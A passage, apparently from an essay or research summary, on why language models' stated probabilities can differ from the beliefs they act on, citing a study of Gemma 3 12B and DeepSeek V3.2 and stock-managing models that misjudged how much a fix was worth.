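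This explanation is plausible for weak models, whose answers vary with a question's wording. It is less convincing for the strongest models, at least on simple decisions, because a single degree of belief predicts so many of their answers. But even a fairly capable model may form its belief only as it reasons. When Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they had written beforehand. The probability a model states in one conversation may therefore differ from the one it acts on in another, even if it acts consistently within each.

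None of the three fully explains the behaviour of the models managing stock, which kept diagnosing problems correctly but paying too much or too little to solve them. The simplest explanation is that they were good at recognising what was wrong but couldn't reliably work out how much a response was worth. This is a failure of reasoning about actions, and it can occur even in a model that always does what it has concluded is best.
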